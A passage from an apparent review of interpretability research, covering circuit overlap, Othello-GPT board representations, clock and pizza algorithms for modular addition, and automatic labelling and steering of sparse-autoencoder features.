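For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every part of the model contributed and selected the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that they selected in at least half of the examples. Consistency is the share of an example's selected parts that belong to this common circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated circuits and calculated

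gap for task A = accuracy lost on A without A's circuit − average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit.

They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They estimated contributions with two methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP).

| Parts of the circuit | Method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
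|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific but varied greatly from one example to the next. The exception was the indirect-object task, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In a smaller test on one model, circuits of SAE features resembled the neuron circuits and were only slightly more consistent.

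Much of the overlap came from MLPs. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 parts shared by all six circuits were MLPs. Wang and colleagues' circuit contains only attention heads, so these results do not apply to it directly. But Li and Subramani cite an earlier study of GPT-2 medium in which 78% of the heads in the indirect-object circuit were also in the circuit for a task about coloured objects.

The method used to find a circuit strongly affected which parts were in it. The overlap between two circuits is the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either. For heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A part's membership in "the addition circuit" may therefore depend more on the method than on the part's role in addition. Some parts did matter mostly for addition,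 though. Ablating the parts in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap may be real and useful, because a model can apply the same general operation to many tasks. Head 10.7, for example, suppresses "Mary" in one sentence and "love" in another. If so, the name of a shared part should describe its operation rather than the task on which researchers first found it. Researchers can't derive such a name from attribution scores, which estimate how much a part matters without describing what it does. To identify head 10.7's operation, they had to study its weights and a broad sample of text.

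## Two small models in which labels can be checked: Othello and modular addition

Researchers can't look up the right label for a feature that seems to stand for Texas, so they also study small networks trained on tasks with exact rules. Those rules determine what a correct label would imply for every input. One such network continues games of Othello, and others add two numbers and output the remainder after division by a fixed number. Researchers had called a representation in the Othello network nonlinear, but it proved linear under a new semantic label. In the addition networks, one semantic label fits every successful model, but different descriptions of the mechanism lead to different predictions about errors.

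### The board in black and white

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal next moves from the list of earlier ones. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The training data did not include the rules, the board states or who made each move.

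After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that the model had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board in the activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, while the network is left unchanged. A linear probe uses only weighted sums, so it finds information that lies along directions. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer, so it can do some computation of its own. Both kinds of probe classified each square as "black", "white" or "empty".

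The linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares in every layer, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model had an internal board, "it does not have a simple linear form".

The size of the linear probes' error suggests that they could detect whether a square held a disc but could recover little about the disc's colour. About 47% of the squares in the data held a disc. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about half the discs, or 23.5% of all squares, which is close to the linear probes' error rates.

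Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the board that the nonlinear probe had found. They adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then let the model continue. Its predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

### The board as mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was wrong on only 0.4% of squares.

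| Labels | Probe | Lowest error, 2022 | Lowest error, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | Not tested | 0.4% |

The reason is a small piece of algebra. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's, and let m be +1 for one of "my" discs and −1 for one of "yours". The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

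colour = t × m.

The colour is the product of t and m, and no weighted sum of t and m equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour even if both are available. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself. The nonlinear step in 2022 was this multiplication, which the probe used to translate the model's categories into the researchers' categories.

The label "the state of the square" didn't specify a frame of reference, and the researchers filled it in with the colours that a person looking at the board would see. A bare x in Word is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be a position in the layout or in the window. Similarly, someone who walks down a street and notes each shop as "left" or "right" records its position accurately, but a reader who takes "left" to mean the north side will find the notes correct on the way out and wrong on the way back.

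"Nonlinear" is a representational label, and the 2022 conclusion was correct for the labels black, white and empty. Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict it. It would be a mistake to call the model's board nonlinear without specifying the semantic labels. They give a similar example from physics. Suppose a model computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law.

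Other evidence favours "mine" and "yours", so the choice of labels is not only a matter of taste. Some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so they switch between odd and even positions at every turn. The relative labels also suit the task because they let the same rule about trapping discs apply to both players. The researchers note that, in hindsight, this encoding makes sense for a symmetrical game.

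Interventions were less helpful in choosing between the labels. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream to flip a disc, then counted how many moves the model wrongly included or left out. The model averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the 2022 method and 2.72 with no intervention. The results fit both labels because, on any single turn, changing a black disc to white is the same edit as changing "mine" to "yours" or the reverse. A researcher can distinguish the labels only by comparing positions with different players to move.

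The third label, "empty", could equally well be "not yet played". In the first layer, the "empty" direction for a square points nearly opposite to the direction for the information that someone has played there, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. Because discs never leave an Othello board, the two labels are true of exactly the same squares, apart from the four in the centre, and telling them apart would require a different game.

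A correct label for the board does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves were often readable in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected. They suggest that the model has more than one circuit for finding legal moves, including simpler ones that work when few empty squares remain.

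### Revisions to the Othello account

Later researchers have mostly kept the relative labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe worked even on a one-layer Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the study to seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found evidence that they represent the board.

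*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. The researchers trained a probe that classified 99.4% of squares correctly, deleted the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe scored 33%, no better than guessing at random among the three labels. This is good evidence against a second linear copy, though a nonlinear one could have survived the deletion.

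Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, call the labels "current" and "opponent". This is an improvement, because "mine" suggests that the model is one of the players, while "current" states the frame of reference. They also question whether each combination of square and state should have its own name. The linear probes use 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, such as "D3 is current" and "D3 is empty". Lee and colleagues trained a probe that builds these from smaller parts:

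score for square s and state c = r_s · B f_c.

Here r_s is a list of 52 numbers for the square, f_c is a pair of numbers for the state, and B is a matrix that the probe computes from the activations. The new probe matched the 99% accuracy of the linear probes with 58% as many parameters. A general-purpose compression of the 192 directions to the same size reached only 85% accuracy, so the division into squares and states captures some real regularity. For a given square, about 60% of the squares with the most similar lists were its neighbours on the board, although the probe was given no information about which squares were adjacent.

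A researcher could therefore either name 192 directions separately or name 64 squares and three states. Lee and colleagues showed that editing the activations using either description produces the correct change in the model's moves. They decline to say that the model itself combines squares and states this way, and they are right to, because the two descriptions give nearly the same directions.

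In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied moves instead of positions and found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones. The probes could also distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing out of turn. Because they did not intervene on the directions the probes found, the label "illegal move" describes something a probe can read but that the model has not been shown to use.

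Cao and colleagues also cite a result that limits where the label "board state" applies. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that tracks the position should then predict the same moves. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games instead predicted a move as legal after one opening but not after another that led to the same position. The label already fit Li and colleagues' own championship model less well. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even their best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. "Board state" is a much better name for what the model trained on random games has learned.

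### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clock arithmetic uses p = 12, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. There are only p² possible inputs, so a researcher can check the semantic label "adds a and b modulo p" on all of them.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does this for p = 113. (Neel Nanda led this study as well as the Othello one, with different co-authors.) They describe an algorithm based on trigonometry, which they call Fourier multiplication:

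1. For a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, the network turns a into the point (cos w_k a, sin w_k a) on a circle, where w_k = 2πk/p. It does the same with b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points into cos w_k(a + b) and sin w_k(a + b). The first, for example, is the product of the two points' cosines minus the product of their sines.
3. For every possible answer c, the last matrices compute cos w_k(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
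4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these values over the different frequencies.

The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers replaced the logits with this formula, the loss on unseen inputs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the rest of the logits had apparently made the network slightly worse. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others improved it a little.

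### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) renamed this algorithm the clock, because it adds angles as a clock hand does, and described a second algorithm, the pizza. They compared two transformers that learned the task with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give equal weight to every position.

Fixed attention makes the clock's second step difficult. The step requires multiplying something computed from a by something computed from b, and ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. With fixed attention, the heads can only add the two points or, equivalently, average them. Trigonometry gives the average as

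(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2)),

where E_a and E_b are the points for a and b. The second factor points in a direction at half the angle of the sum. The first factor sets the distance from the centre, and if it is negative, it moves the point to the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have averages on one line through the centre. Each answer owns two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name comes from.

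The network still has to double the angle and ignore which of the two slices the point is in. It can do both with absolute values, since |cos x| − |sin x| is approximately cos 2x, and the MLP's neurons can easily compute an absolute value. For one frequency, the two algorithms give these logits:

clock: cos w_k(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos w_k(a + b − c).

The pizza logit has an extra factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, and the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In the full networks, they also measured the fraction of the variation in the right answer's logit that remained when a − b was held fixed. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

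The semantic label fits every network that can add, including those that neither "clock" nor "pizza" describes. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and in deeper ones the share was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves that the researchers did not fully analyse.

### Zero plus six

With p = 12 and the single frequency k = 1, each number is 30 degrees further round the circle than the one before, as on a clock face. The following pairs all add up to 6.

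| a, b | Average of the two points | Clock logit for 6 | Pizza logit for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4 | (0, 0.87) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1, 5 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 6 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The averages move down a line towards the centre. For 0 and 6, the points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which average to (0, 0). The pizza logit is then zero for every answer from 0 to 11, so the logits don't favour any answer. The clock adds the angles 0° and 180° to get 180°, the position of 6. Its logit is 1 for the answer 6, 0.87 for 5 and 7, and −1 for 0.

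The same thing happens with 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and every other pair on opposite sides of the circle. Their averages all fall at the centre, although their sums differ. Someone who knows only that a network "adds modulo 12" would expect it to get all 144 inputs right, but knowing that it is a pizza with frequency 1 would let them predict that it will fail on the 12 inputs where a and b are six apart.

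Zhong and colleagues observed this pattern in trained networks. When they removed all but one circle from the embeddings, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The clock network also made mistakes with one circle, but its accuracy did not depend on a − b. The complete networks did not make these errors, so the difference in mechanism would have been hard to notice from their answers alone.

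### How several frequencies repair the errors

Other frequencies arrange the same numbers in a different order, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network in Zhong and colleagues' study had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 23 + 56, which is 20 modulo 59, the two inputs are almost opposite on the frequency-17 circle, where the extra factor is 0.03. On the other two circles the factor is 0.53 and 0.34, so those circles still give 20 the highest score.

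Another reason clock networks need several frequencies is that one circle hardly distinguishes the right answer from its neighbours. On the circle with frequency 17 and p = 59, the neighbours of 20 are 13 and 27, and their clock logits are 0.994, against 1 for 20. A little noise could put either of them ahead of 20. But 27 is far from 20 on the circle with frequency 3, where its logit is −0.62, and its logit is only 0.19 on the circle with frequency 44. If the three circles have equal weight, the total logit is 0.56 for 27 and 3 for 20.

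The example with p = 12 is harder to repair because 12 is not prime, and adding more circles of the same kind would not help. For 0 + 6, every odd frequency gives a pizza logit of zero for all answers, and every even frequency puts 0 and 6 at the same point, which makes them indistinguishable.

Zhong and colleagues found a second kind of circle in pizza networks and called it an accompanying pizza. The network places the numbers on this circle at twice the original frequency, so points that were opposite on the original circle coincide. It then computes the logits at the original frequency with the sign reversed. For 0 and 6, the doubled angles are 0° and 360°, so both points are (1, 0). The logit for c is −cos(30° × c), which is highest when c is 6.

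On its own this circle gives bad answers when a and b are close together, because its logit for the right answer is −cos w_k(a − b). Combining it with the original circle solves the problem. If the accompanying circle has half the weight of the original, the total for the right answer is

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| − ½ cos w_k(a − b),

which is never below 0.5. The wrong answers all get less, since the remaining factor, cos w_k(a + b − c), is largest at the right answer.

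In the trained pizza network, one circle gave an accuracy of 32.8%, the first three gave 91.4%, and adding the three accompanying circles raised it to 100%. The accompanying circles alone gave only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the accompanying circles matter mainly early in training and that the network later relies on the original ones.

### Two names for one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They name it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, according to which a number's remainders for suitable smaller divisors determine the number. For example, 6 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4.

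A prime such as 59 can't be split up in this way, so the networks use an approximate method. Each circle narrows the answer to a group of neighbours, such as 13, 20 and 27, and the right answer is the number that appears in every group. McCracken and colleagues found that this description fitted both kinds of transformer and networks made only of MLPs. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p. The researchers compare the clock and the pizza to two versions of a standard search program that store their data in different structures. In Marr's terms, their name for the method still describes an algorithm, but in less detail.

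Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two implementations are the same. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained models and examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons, grouped by frequency. In both models, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the same disc, so the network labelled a clock contained a pizza circuit. They also compared 703 trained networks of each kind and found almost identical distributions of neuron phases. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

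The finding about the disc is convincing, but it concerns only one place in the network. Zhong and colleagues had explicitly defined the pizza by the pattern in its logits, not by the circuit that produces it, and the logits of their two models differed. A network could have the disc in the middle and still produce outputs that hardly depend on a − b. So "pizza" now has two definitions, much like "induction head". "Clock network" sometimes means only a network with ordinary attention. The calculation for 0 + 6 holds for any network whose logits follow the pizza formula, whatever kind of attention it has.

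Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a third shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. The torus keeps the angles of a and b separate. Adding the two points flattens it into the disc, so the researchers regard both shapes as members of one family.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how neurons that are individually unreliable produce a correct sum. They trained a network with 512 neurons for p = 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and its weights traced a cosine wave with some starting angle, or phase, φ. The phase of its output weights was 2φ. In their theoretical version, the neuron squares its input, and its contribution to the logit of c is

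(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² × cos(wc + 2φ).

For a single neuron, this expression contains several terms that have nothing to do with the sum. But the phases of the neurons at each frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted terms average to zero, which He and colleagues compare to majority voting. What remains is

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos w(a + b − c),

the pizza formula with its extra factor squared.

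If we add this up over all 11 frequencies with equal weights, the highest logit is at a + b, and two smaller peaks, half as high above the background, are at 2a and 2b. So for 5 + 9, the runners-up to 14 should be 10 and 18. The label "adds modulo 23" gives no reason to expect those two numbers.

The mechanism can also be present when the semantic label is false. Nanda and colleagues' network memorised its training examples long before it could add other pairs, and Barez and colleagues note that the circuit for addition grew gradually while test accuracy was still poor. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme example in MLPs whose input weights looked more like square waves than cosines, and whose output phase was the sum of the two input phases. Some of these networks had learned from data with so many wrong answers that their accuracy was only 0.40%.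 When the researchers extracted the phases from these networks and combined them with clean waves of their own to build idealised versions, accuracy rose to 95.8%. The original networks could not add, but their weights already contained most of the phases that addition requires.

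## Automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can check labels against the rules of Othello or modular addition, but they have no such rules for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model. An SAE also yields thousands or millions of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers have another language model write the labels. The usual method starts from the texts that activate a feature, so it produces an input description. Newer methods start from the tokens the feature promotes or from the feature's weights, and they often give the same feature a different label.

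### Writing a label

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, and most work on SAE features has followed their approach. EleutherAI, a research organisation that released an open version in July 2024, describes these steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record how active the feature is at every token.
2. Choose ten to forty excerpts in which the feature is active, often the ones where it is most active.
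3. Mark the activating tokens and give the excerpts to a language model.
4. Ask that model for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.

In EleutherAI's example, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a sensible label would be "idioms". Labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

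The choice of excerpts affects the label. When EleutherAI used only the strongest activations, the labels were too narrow and did not fit texts on which the feature was weakly active. Labels based on excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths did better. Giving the labelling model extra help, such as room to reason step by step, did not significantly improve scores and tended to make the labels vaguer.

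### Scoring a label

Researchers score a label by testing whether someone who knows only the label can predict when the feature will be active. They usually use a language model to make these predictions as well.

| Method | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Estimate the feature's activation at every token | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Pick out the excerpts that activate the feature | Share of excerpts classified correctly |
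| Fuzzing | Judge whether the right tokens are marked in each excerpt | Share of excerpts classified correctly |
| Generation | Write new texts that should activate the feature | Number of texts that do |

EleutherAI illustrates what can go wrong with a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. For detection, EleutherAI used 50 activating excerpts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random excerpts that did not activate the feature. The score was

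balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating excerpts accepted + share of other excerpts rejected).

Given the broad label, the scoring model would accept all 50 activating excerpts. It would probably also reject all 20 random excerpts, since few of them would contain "stop", so a wrong label could score 100%. If half of the 20 had contained "stop" in other contexts, the score would have been ½ × (1 + 0.5) = 75%. EleutherAI acknowledges that random excerpts are a weak test of whether a label is too broad, and also experimented with excerpts that activate a similar feature.

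Simulation has the same weakness and needs about 30 times as much text in the prompt as detection. Across features, simulation scores correlated at 0.61 with the average of the detection and fuzzing scores. In the generation test, many labels yielded no text that activated the feature, perhaps because they left out necessary context.

A label can score low because of the feature it describes. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automatic labels fail, describes features that are active on texts with no coherent pattern, and pairs of features that divide one concept without a clear boundary. No short label would work well for these. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that automatic label scores rarely differ significantly between SAE designs, so they are of little use for choosing the best SAE.

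### What an input description leaves out

None of these four scoring methods changes the feature or measures its effect on the model's output, so even a perfect score would show only that the label predicts when the feature is active.

That is enough for some purposes. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use features as tags for sorting and comparing documents. They run text through a Llama model and record which of about 61,500 labelled features activate. By comparing chatbots' answers this way, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. The features' effects on Llama's output did not matter for this work because they were studying the answers, not Llama.

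Anyone who wants to understand the model itself also needs to know how a feature affects its output. EleutherAI found a feature in a Pythia model that was active on a mixture of prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks. The labelling model found no useful pattern until it received a list of the tokens the feature promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself". The feature evidently served to promote feminine pronouns. That label would probably do badly in a detection test, because the scoring model would have to infer where Pythia was about to predict such a pronoun.

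Features like this may be more common near the output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites an early SAE study in which label scores were lower in later layers, and suggests that researchers may need to look at how those features affect the output.

### Labels from promoted tokens

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two automatic ways to describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. Both produce a list of tokens, which a language model then summarises.

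The first, VocabProj, projects the feature's direction v onto the vocabulary:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v).

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling of the residual stream, and W_U is the matrix that turns the stream into logits. The result w has one number for every token. Suppose the stream held only two numbers and the feature's direction was (0.8, 0.6). Ignoring the rescaling, a token whose row in W_U was (1, 0.5) would get 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the feature would promote it. A token with the row (0, −1) would get −0.6, so the feature would suppress it. The researchers gave the labelling model the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest.

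VocabProj takes little compute but measures only a feature's direct effect. The second method, TokenChange, also includes effects through later layers. The researchers ran the model on 32 random passages and recorded its logits, then ran it again with the feature fixed at a high value. They averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions and passages, and gave the labelling model the tokens that changed most.

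They compared these methods with labels from activating texts, which they call MaxAct, on 12,160 units.

| Model | Units | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | SAE features | 4,160 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | SAE features | 2,560 |
| GPT-2 small | SAE features | 2,880 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | MLP neurons | 2,560 |

### An input test and an output test

For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. This test is lenient, but a random label would usually pass less than half the time, because sparse features are often inactive on all ten sentences and a tie counts as a failure.

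For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two other features chosen at random. A second language model was given the label and had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched it. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The researchers amplified the features at several strengths because a feature's effect can change with strength.

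On every model, MaxAct did better than the other two methods on the input test and worse on the output test. Two sets of results show the pattern:

| Method | Output test, Gemma-2 residual-stream features | Input test, Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 49.2% | 85.6% |
| VocabProj | 56.5% | 71.2% |
| TokenChange | 54.9% | 74.0% |

The margins of error are about two percentage points, so the differences from MaxAct are unlikely to be chance. They are also unsurprising, because a label based on promoted tokens should help to identify text in which the model has just produced those tokens. More importantly, even the output-based labels failed over 40% of the time on Gemma's residual-stream features, although the judge only had to distinguish the right continuations from those of two random features.

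Combining the evidence usually helped. On Gemma's residual-stream features, labels based on both activating texts and projected tokens passed the input test 66.9% of the time, about ten percentage points more than MaxAct alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that this test favours longer descriptions, because they give the sentence-writer more chances to include an activating token. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a later labelling method, uses essentially the same two tests.

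The most persuasive example for combining input and output descriptions is a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition and promotes the concept of war. Its input description would be "competitive business", and its output description would be "war". From the two together, a reader could infer phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which they would not expect from either description alone.

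To see how often the two descriptions differ, the researchers compared them by hand for 100 Gemma features.

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| The output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They included only labels that had passed both tests, so these shares may not hold for features in general. Still, the two methods gave noticeably different labels in 59 cases out of 100, and both labels had some supporting evidence.

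Output descriptions can also cover features that never seem to be active. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of features are "dead", meaning that no text in the usual collection activates them. The researchers wrote prompts based on the tokens these features would promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the dead features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from MLPs. Many "dead" features can therefore be activated by text outside the usual collection. The result is weaker evidence that the new labels were right, because the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, and most of the successful ones were a single token after the marker that begins a text.

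Lists of tokens are also unsuitable for some features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention features that depend on position in the text, which no list of tokens would describe naturally.

### Features to steer with

Someone who wants a model to write about hair might search for a feature labelled "hair" and amplify it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains why this often fails. The paper gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that rank highest when the feature is projected onto the vocabulary.

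The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are also in this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and calculated

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p,

where r is the rank of the listed token that the model now considers likeliest, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in P over its value without amplification. Since r is usually tiny compared with |V| when p is high, a high score means roughly that the model has become likely to produce one of the listed tokens.

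A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B activated on the word "primary" and had "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it by a suitable amount, the model wrote about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

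The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Input scores were high in the first half of each model and close to zero in the last third, where output scores rose. Both scores tended to be low in between. Few features scored high on both, and those that did were often awkward to steer with. One such feature had "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses".

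Arad and colleagues found that features rarely both respond strongly to a word and make the model produce that word. Many features could still have both a good input description and a good output description, because the input score is high only if a feature is active on the same tokens that it promotes. The business feature is active on business text but promotes "war", so its input score would probably be close to zero even though its input description is clear.

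They advise ignoring features with low output scores when steering. They report that this made SAE steering two to three times as good as in earlier results on a benchmark called AxBench. Part of the gain came from their own setup, which did better than the earlier one even without filtering. Within their setup, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Asking the model in the prompt, instead of steering it, scored above 1.07 in both comparisons.

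Arad and colleagues also cite a test from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which scored features on how interpretable their effects were. These scores had a weak negative correlation with scores based on inputs. A high score for an input description is therefore no reason to expect that amplifying the feature will produce an effect matching the label.

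### What the weights show

An SAE feature has two sets of weights. The encoder weights determine what activates it, and the decoder weights are the direction it adds to the rewritten activations. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, a study first posted in January 2026, use both sets to describe features without collecting any activating texts. If e is a feature's list of encoder weights and d its decoder direction, they calculate four things:

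| Calculation | What it shows |
|---|---|
| W_E e | Which input tokens the feature responds to |
| W_U norm(d) | Which output tokens it promotes |
| W_Q norm(d) | How it changes what a head in the next layer searches for from this position |
| W_K norm(d) | How it changes which searches find this position |

W_E holds the model's initial vector for each token, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices an attention head uses to compute queries and keys. The second calculation is VocabProj again. The last two describe an effect on attention, which token lists do not show.

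In the earlier owl example, the induction head finds "owl" because that position carries the information "old came before". Suppose an SAE had a feature for that information. The feature would help the head find "owl" but wouldn't need to promote any word itself, so a list of the tokens it promotes might look like noise even though the prediction depends on the feature.

Liu and Deng looked for features with clear token lists by checking whether a feature's top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and whether its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. They called features that passed all three tests "semantic". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models qualified on the output side. The exact share means little, because they set each cut-off at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. The category is also narrower than its name suggests,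 since a feature that promotes "Texas", "Austin" and "Houston" could fail the spelling test even though its meaning is obvious.

In Llama-3.1 8B, features in the first layers had clear lists of input tokens but almost never clear lists of output tokens. The share with clear output lists rose to over half in the last layer. In the Gemma models, both kinds of list were clear most often at the beginning and end of the network. Gemma uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so a feature that recognises a word can appear to promote it too.

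Arad and colleagues studied only Gemma-2, so their result may not extend to Llama. Their input score is based on whether the tokens a feature responds to, such as "primary", are also among the tokens it appears to promote. Early features in Llama have no clear output tokens, so the score would probably miss many features that recognise words.

For attention, Liu and Deng calculated how strongly each feature, used as a query, would match every other feature, used as a key. They looked for query specialists and key hubs. In at least one head, a query specialist directs more than 95% of its attention to ten other features, while a key hub receives a large share of attention from several features. They found both kinds at every depth in all three models. In Gemma-2, the counts of both rose and fell every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attending to nearby text and attending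 to all of it.

The calculation treats features one at a time, but many are active at a real position, so Liu and Deng checked the results by ablation. They removed a specialist while the model processed a text that activated it strongly, and compared the effect with that of removing an ordinary feature active at the same position. Depending on the layer and model, the typical effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large for query specialists and 9 to 37 times as large for key hubs. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature with a clear output list changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparison feature did.

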